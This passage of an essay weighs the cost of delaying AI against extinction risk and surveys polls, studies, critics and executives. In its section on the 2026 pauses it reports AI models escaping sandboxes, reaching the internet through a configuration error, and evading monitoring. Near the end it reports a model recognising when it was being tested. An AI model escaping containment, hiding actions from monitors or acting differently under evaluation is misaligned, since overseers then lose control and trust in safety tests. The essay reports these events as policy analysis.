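| 11 days | 1.9 million | 0.02 percentage points |
| 6 weeks | 7 million | 0.09 points |
| 90 days | 15 million | 0.2 points |
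| 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 points |
| 60 years | more than half of the people now alive | more than 50 points |

By this count, the open-ended treaty makes sense only for people who think, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who put the risk at 10 per cent could justify a delay of at most about thirteen years, even if the delay removed the danger completely.

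A short pause is less likely to become permanent and leaves a smaller overhang, but it gives researchers less time. A pause can also come too soon. Bostrom warns that if a pause achieves nothing because the systems are still too weak to learn from, people will be less willing to pause again when it would help.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, that it stopped training models for release for two weeks and restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. About three weeks later, despite any fixes OpenAI had made in August, a research model used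 a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

The second pause lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 1 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and internal use of its most advanced models. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

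OpenAI said the exercise led to software patches, tighter network restrictions and better monitoring. It was also reassured to find no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the models resumed training without internet access.

These are real gains in security, and they came quickly, which fits Bostrom's assumption that safety work speeds up once researchers can test the actual system. But most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production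 safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The gains are also in containment rather than alignment, so they make an agent less able to escape but don't change what it would do if it got out.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next frontier model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and customers kept the models they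 already had.

Amodei said the pause let Anthropic put more people on safety and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Most of those vulnerabilities may have had nothing to do with an AI escaping or seizing control. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this delay, or either of OpenAI's, lowered the chance of a catastrophe. In early December Anthropic's delay was still running, and Amodei had said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

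Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next one, which is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors. A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as the work gets faster. If a new generation takes six months to build, 14 days adds 8 per cent to the time, but if AI cut the work to six weeks, the same wait would add a third.

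OpenAI's two pauses ended within weeks, so neither became permanent. They are weak evidence about whether a pause under a treaty would end, because a company with rivals has a strong reason to start again. Anthropic's delay postpones the world's benefits from AI only to the extent that Anthropic would have delivered them first, since other companies can go on training. Any extra safety applies only to Anthropic's models, unless its competitors copy what it learns.

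## How has the reply fared in public since 2023?

Many people already wanted AI to slow down by the time OpenAI and Anthropic held back their models in 2026, but that is poor evidence that the safety reply persuaded them. They may have feared for their jobs, distrusted the companies or doubted that the benefits would ever come, and none of these reasons depends on the difference between postponing a benefit and losing it permanently.

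### A long AI summer

The best-known call for a slowdown is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme technological risks, published it about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared protocols for making AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

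The letter's closing paragraph contains a mild form of the reply. The signatories wrote that humanity, having built powerful AI systems, could now reap the rewards while society adapted, and they urged people to "enjoy a long AI summer, not rush unprepared into a fall." The rewards they had in mind came from AI that already existed. The institute repeated in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

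This was a good answer to people who enjoyed using ChatGPT and feared losing it, but it did little for Cason's terminally ill patients, whose hopes rested on systems that nobody had built yet and a moratorium would delay. The signatories also did not appeal to longtermism. They asked whether people should risk losing control of "our civilization", but did not mention future generations or count the future lives that a catastrophe would prevent.

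A year later Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the letter had started a global debate. Its signatories included AI experts and industry executives, but the big labs had gone on training larger models. In 2025 the institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. That statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

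The 2025 wording is closer to the reply, because it describes a ban that could end. It also includes something like the majority consent that Häggström asks for. But it sets no date, so Bostrom's worry that a ban might never end still applies. The signatures also do not show why people signed, since a translator who fears for her income and a philosopher who worries about the next billion years could both have done so.

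### Scholars of present harms

Researchers whose work the pause letter cited were among its earliest critics. Its first footnote listed *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

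The four scholars made their case in a joint statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought the letter buried these under fear and hype about imagined "powerful digital minds". They called longtermism "a dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI systems already do to people, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They linked the Future of Life Institute to a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

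That is a fair summary of the future Bostrom described in 2003, but the letter's case for a pause did not depend on it. The scholars also went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the present harms, since it asked for watermarks, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions to cope with economic disruption. Still, the scholars were not the only ones to look at who was behind the letter. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many experts had noted that some of the campaign's organisers and supporters subscribed to longtermism, a philosophy that critics trace back to the eugenics movement. A footnote in the letter made matters worse by listing eugenics beside human cloning as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. The scholars replied that eugenics has done real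 harm from the nineteenth century to the present.

Their deepest disagreement with the reply is about what is at stake. They warned against being distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". If both are fantasies, there is little to lose by delaying AI or by rushing it, and so no trade-off to calculate. They also rejected the idea that AI development is "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists, gig workers and the workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs.

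Like Cason, Mitchell spoke for people who are suffering now and criticized campaigners who seemed to overlook them. But Cason wanted AI sooner for the sake of the sick, while Mitchell wanted companies to answer for the harm they were already doing, which might well slow them down. People who put the present generation first can therefore disagree about how fast AI should be developed.

### The charge of murder

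The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the cost-of-delay warning in especially harsh terms in October 2023. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by AI that was stopped from existing (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them, and Andreessen's charge ignores the distinction. If he is right to ignore it, a year's delay amounts to at most 62 million murders, assuming AI would have ended all death at once. But launching a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 830 million murders in expectation, about as many as thirteen years of delay. The charge is therefore persuasive only to someone who already believes the risk is very small.

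The next day another writer in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end". This is a short version of the safety reply, and it counts present lives on both sides. The writer also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Hardly anyone was, but Andreessen's supporters could answer that a pause on the most powerful general models would slow medicine anyway if those models were about to do most of the research. Andreessen has less reason than most people to ignore future generations, since he looks forward in his manifesto to a world population of 50 billion.

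Three years later, optimists were still disputing the danger more often than the logic of the reply. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, Messer (2026) wrote that the death of humanity is not coming, that everyone who tells that story is selling something, and that the most magical age in history is about to arrive. If he is right, waiting cannot make anyone safer and every year of delay is a pure loss. The Stochastic Parrots scholars, who agree with Messer on little else, also regard talk of extinction as a kind of salesmanship.

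The Effective Altruism Forum essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes a more careful argument for speed. It grants that if AI systems replaced humanity, it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive. But it argues that intelligence that began on Earth could still spread across the universe, so the disaster would be "localized" and short-term rather than astronomical, and Bostrom's 2003 argument, strictly interpreted, would not apply to it.

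Whether this is right depends on what the AI successors would be like and how well their lives would go. If their future would be as good as ours, the reply can no longer rest on the enormous numbers of future lives that made almost any delay worthwhile, and the comparison is only between present lives. To be worthwhile, a year's delay must then cut the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point. This objection damages the reply more than Andreessen's accusation does, and people can accept it without denying that AI could kill everyone.

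### How bad would extinction be?

The reply depends on the idea that a permanent loss is different in kind from a temporary one. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people see it that way, in experiments that did not involve AI. Adapting a thought experiment of Parfit's, they asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants which gap in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying.

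The gap between no catastrophe and 80 per cent of people dying contains four times as many deaths as the gap between 80 per cent and everyone, so people who care mainly about deaths should choose the first. People who think extinction is uniquely bad, because it also ends humanity's future, should choose the second. Parfit held the second view and correctly expected most people to disagree with him. Only 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the Americans chose the second gap.

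Other participants, chosen at random, saw altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras, because the researchers thought people would feel less strongly about the individual victims. In another, nobody died, but 80 or 100 per cent of people became unable to have children. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover if some people survived but would have no future if none did. In the last, they told participants that unless everyone died, humanity would survive for a very long time, after a recovery if necessary, in a world without war, crime or depression.

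| Version of the question | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The American result for sterility was not reliably different from the result without a prompt. University of Oxford students saw two versions and gave similar answers, 37 per cent without a prompt and 77 per cent with the utopia. Among people whose main cause was preventing existential catastrophe, the shares were 86 and 95 per cent, though only 65 of them answered the question about the gaps.

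The reminder is the part of the study closest to the reply, since both contrast a loss that people can recover from with one they cannot. It roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, though half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still did not. Thinking briefly about the long term is enough to change some people's minds, and in every sample of the public, those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful thought might persuade more people, but say this needs further research.

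The utopia result matters more for AI, because AI's enthusiasts promise an extremely good future. Describing such a future to participants made extinction seem worse to them. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. This suggests that the reply should appeal most to people who believe most strongly in AI's benefits. The examples of Andreessen and Messer suggest why it has not won them over, since both men expect a marvellous future but are convinced that the danger is small or imaginary. Participants were also not told that the utopia might arrive in their own lifetimes, or that protecting it might mean dying before it came, so the experiment leaves out the conflict that makes delay so hard to accept.

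Most people's unprompted answers still support a short delay. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe with survivors is bad in proportion to the number of deaths. If they judge the gap between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying to be greater than the gap between 80 per cent dying and extinction, they think extinction is less than twice as bad as losing 80 per cent of humanity, and so less than 1.6 times as bad as the deaths alone. On that view, one percentage point of extinction risk equals at most 133 million deaths, or just over two years of delay. Counting only the deaths gives 16 months. The typical participant would therefore accept a short pause that made AI noticeably safer, but not one of many decades for a tiny cut in risk.

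The survey of 183 Americans also tested almost directly the impersonal view that makes the astronomical numbers count, by asking whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint of 4. Yet 78 per cent of respondents called human extinction bad, and they felt a strong moral obligation to prevent it. The LessWrong commenter who took research of this kind as a sign that people care little about posterity was therefore only partly right.

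#### Priorities that do not move

A later set of studies gives less reason to hope that explaining the arithmetic will persuade the public. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese people between 2022 and 2024. Of 185 Americans asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 63 per cent agreed. But when 251 others ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

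People ranked preventing human extinction low even though they thought extinction was possible. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. Nearly all of the Americans asked thought that humanity could do something to reduce the chance. But the median American said it would have to reach 30 per cent for preventing extinction to become the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent.

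Coleman and colleagues tried to change these judgements in two experiments. In one, they first asked half of a thousand Americans how likely a threat to a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the larger stakes of extinction stand out, and the median probability at which preventing extinction became the top priority fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Participants' preferences between spending on preventing extinction and on healthcare, education and other issues hardly changed.

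The other involved 568 Americans, some of whom spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, which is the reasoning behind the reply. They practised on cases such as an unlikely volcanic eruption, and the researchers then told them to use the method on the remaining questions. The training had no effect on their priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5. Coleman and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants did not know how to apply the lesson to extinction, already reasoned in roughly that way, or had more or less fixed priorities.

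The researchers list as a limitation that they did not examine how strongly people favor those now alive. Participants rated the duty to protect future generations among the strongest reasons why extinction would be bad, but they also ranked healthcare first. Warnings about delaying AI appeal directly to that concern, which gives their supporters an advantage that no calculation about risk removes.

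### What the polls measure

Polls from 2026 show that many Americans are uneasy about AI. According to Pew Research figures in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), only 16 per cent expect AI to be positive for society, while 40 per cent expect it to be negative, 31 per cent expect equal good and bad, and 13 per cent are unsure. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that two-thirds of Americans across the political spectrum think AI is moving too fast.

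Neither figure shows that people would accept later benefits in return for greater safety. Someone who expects AI to do more harm than good believes they give up nothing by slowing it down. The reply addresses people who want the benefits, and fewer than one American in five expects the good to outweigh the bad. Unease about AI also has many sources. The Salon article is an interview with the writer Cory Doctorow, who regards AI mainly as a labour issue and wants the investment bubble to burst. He rejects the idea that AI will one day be smarter than people as a misguided talking point, so his opposition to the industry doesn't depend on fear of extinction or hope of immortality.

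The studies by Coleman and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with poll questions that mention no trade-offs. Most people called preventing extinction the highest priority when they considered it alone, but put it near the bottom when they had to compare it with healthcare. Support for slowing AI might shrink in the same way if pollsters asked people to weigh it against earlier cures, though it might not, since many people doubt the cures are coming.

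Two readers of Piper's 2023 essay disagreed about what such a poll would find. One asked whether anyone would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that everyone on board would die. The other agreed that nearly everybody would refuse a flight to an ordinary country, but expected a much more mixed response if the plane were going to a utopia without scarcity, conflict or disease. The second reader thought the main ethical problem was that with AI everyone has to board, whatever they prefer.

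Both were guessing. None of the polls and experiments described here tests the reply, because none gave people a choice between AI soon at a higher risk and AI later at a lower one. Nor did the researchers compare an appeal on behalf of future generations with one on behalf of people now alive. The reminder that Schubert and colleagues gave participants comes closest. It made people think extinction was worse, but they were not asked to give anything up to prevent it.

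Rodriguez tells listeners that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and everyone could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now. She argues that today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy, and that people have barely begun to use them. This repeats the "long AI summer" argument, now with much better models. It makes the loss from delay seem smaller and appeals even to listeners who never think about the far future, but it cannot reassure anyone who believes that only superintelligence will cure them.

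### People with something to lose by waiting

Cason asked campaigners to think of people with terminal illnesses. Some people who have faced serious illness, themselves or in their families, have since answered him.

One reader of Piper's essay had thought about the question while his wife was dying. He still believed that the risks were too great and that the balance favoured caution, even if people like her would not benefit. He wrote that cost-benefit analysis is often very sad like that. He also thought people overstated both the risks and the benefits of advanced AI. He made the safety reply as its defenders would want it made, accepting that delay has victims, one of whom he knew. But this was his judgement as the survivor, and his wife had a greater interest in speed than he did.

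Another reader compared a pause with the ethics of medical trials, where the rules already mean that some patients miss a treatment that arrives a few years too late. The comparison is good, but trial rules protect participants and the patients who would take a bad drug, while a pause protects everybody, including people who would rather take the risk.

In June 2026 Emma Pierson, a computer scientist, published the most detailed answer, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, in The Atlantic. She and her mother, who developed breast cancer at 45, carry a mutation that greatly raises their risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. One in four carriers develops breast cancer by the age of 40. Pierson is 35 and had her ovaries removed a few weeks before she wrote the article. As a student she wanted to use AI to detect cancer, and her mentor was Dario Amodei, then a young researcher,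 who later predicted that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent.

Pierson nevertheless found herself hoping that GPT-6 would be a disappointment, mainly because she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, "certainly not enough to bet my life on it". AI does best where it can generate unlimited data and experiment freely, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Data on cancer are finite and come from experiments and clinical trials that faster computers don't speed up, and nobody may experiment freely on patients. She adds that scientists have yet to make full use of existing AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures but has not yet transformed drug development.

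She would cheer for the arrival of more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result. But its effects are much broader, and she thinks society is moving too fast to make sure they are good. Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it stopped the model from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

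Pierson's case for delay therefore differs from the standard reply. She argues that patients lose little by waiting, because the cure is not close, and that institutions are not ready. She does not appeal to extinction or future generations. Someone who shared Amodei's optimism about medicine could accept everything she writes about institutions and still think she was asking patients to give up a great deal.

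The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) relies even more heavily on doubting that AI will cure cancer. Its host, Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, presented the opposing case that if the technology really can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down, even because of serious risks, is "essentially letting people die". His guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, argues that the promise of a cure is false and that companies use it to justify a dangerous race.

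Javorsky may well be right about how hard it is to cure cancer, but building the case on that point concedes too much, because it suggests that slowing down would be wrong if the cure were real. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If superintelligence would cure every case on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean that many deaths, and lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points would make up for them. A campaigner can grant the cure and still defend a pause, as the reply was meant to allow. Doubting the cure also leads back to the mistake Piper criticised in 2023, when she objected to people on her own side calling the benefits trivial.

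A few essays and comments cannot show what patients in general think. People who write about AI for magazines and forums are unusual, and the old and the dying, who gain most from moving quickly in Bostrom's model, are less likely to write. But these responses do show that people who are ill, or have lost someone to illness, do not always favour speed.

### Executives and a president

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, the same month as Pierson's essay. He wants the United States to regulate the most powerful AI models roughly as it regulates airplanes, and does not ask for a pause. Independent experts would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He adds that the most powerful systems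 may soon look less like airplanes than like nuclear materials, and that governments might then need stronger measures.

For medicine he recommends the opposite. Regulators in America and Europe typically take seven to eight years to approve a new drug, and he expects AI to produce more candidates than they can handle. He suggests that agencies prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dosage in place of slow experiments, once the predictions prove reliable. He also suggests faster routes for treatments that work unusually well. He writes that "the last thing we want" is for the benefits of AI to slow down while its risks loom large.

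This is a practical response to the cost-of-delay warning because it separates the technology that might cause a catastrophe from the cures people are waiting for. Suppose such reforms cut two years from the approval of a drug designed by AI, and a two-year pause delays the drug's discovery by the same amount. A patient would then receive the drug on the same date as she would with neither the reforms nor the pause. But the pause would still delay her treatment, because the reforms alone would get her the drug two years earlier.

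Amodei also rejects the popular industry view that AI has an image problem and needs better marketing. He writes that people worry because they "correctly perceive that its risks are real". He sees public concern as democratic accountability at work, while Messer sees the story behind that concern as something people sell.

By September, Amodei was asking for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he accepted a delay of a year or two for alignment work, although he expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade. He is the clearest recent example of someone stating the reply in full. Pierson and her old mentor had both come to want a slower pace, though she expects patients to lose little from it and he expects a real loss.

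Other executives responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The agreement is weak evidence that the reply has persuaded anyone, because the executives may have been thinking of the summer's security failures, regulation or their reputations.

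Even a company that sincerely accepts the reply might not act on it. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. No company wants to slow down first, even if they all believe that slowing down would make AI safer. She notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules so it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. She credits OpenAI for pausing its largest training run to tighten security around its Astra model. But she adds that outside testers then told the company they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it could often recognise that they were testing it, and that OpenAI still released it.

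Governments could solve that problem by slowing every company at once, but Donald Trump refused to. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.
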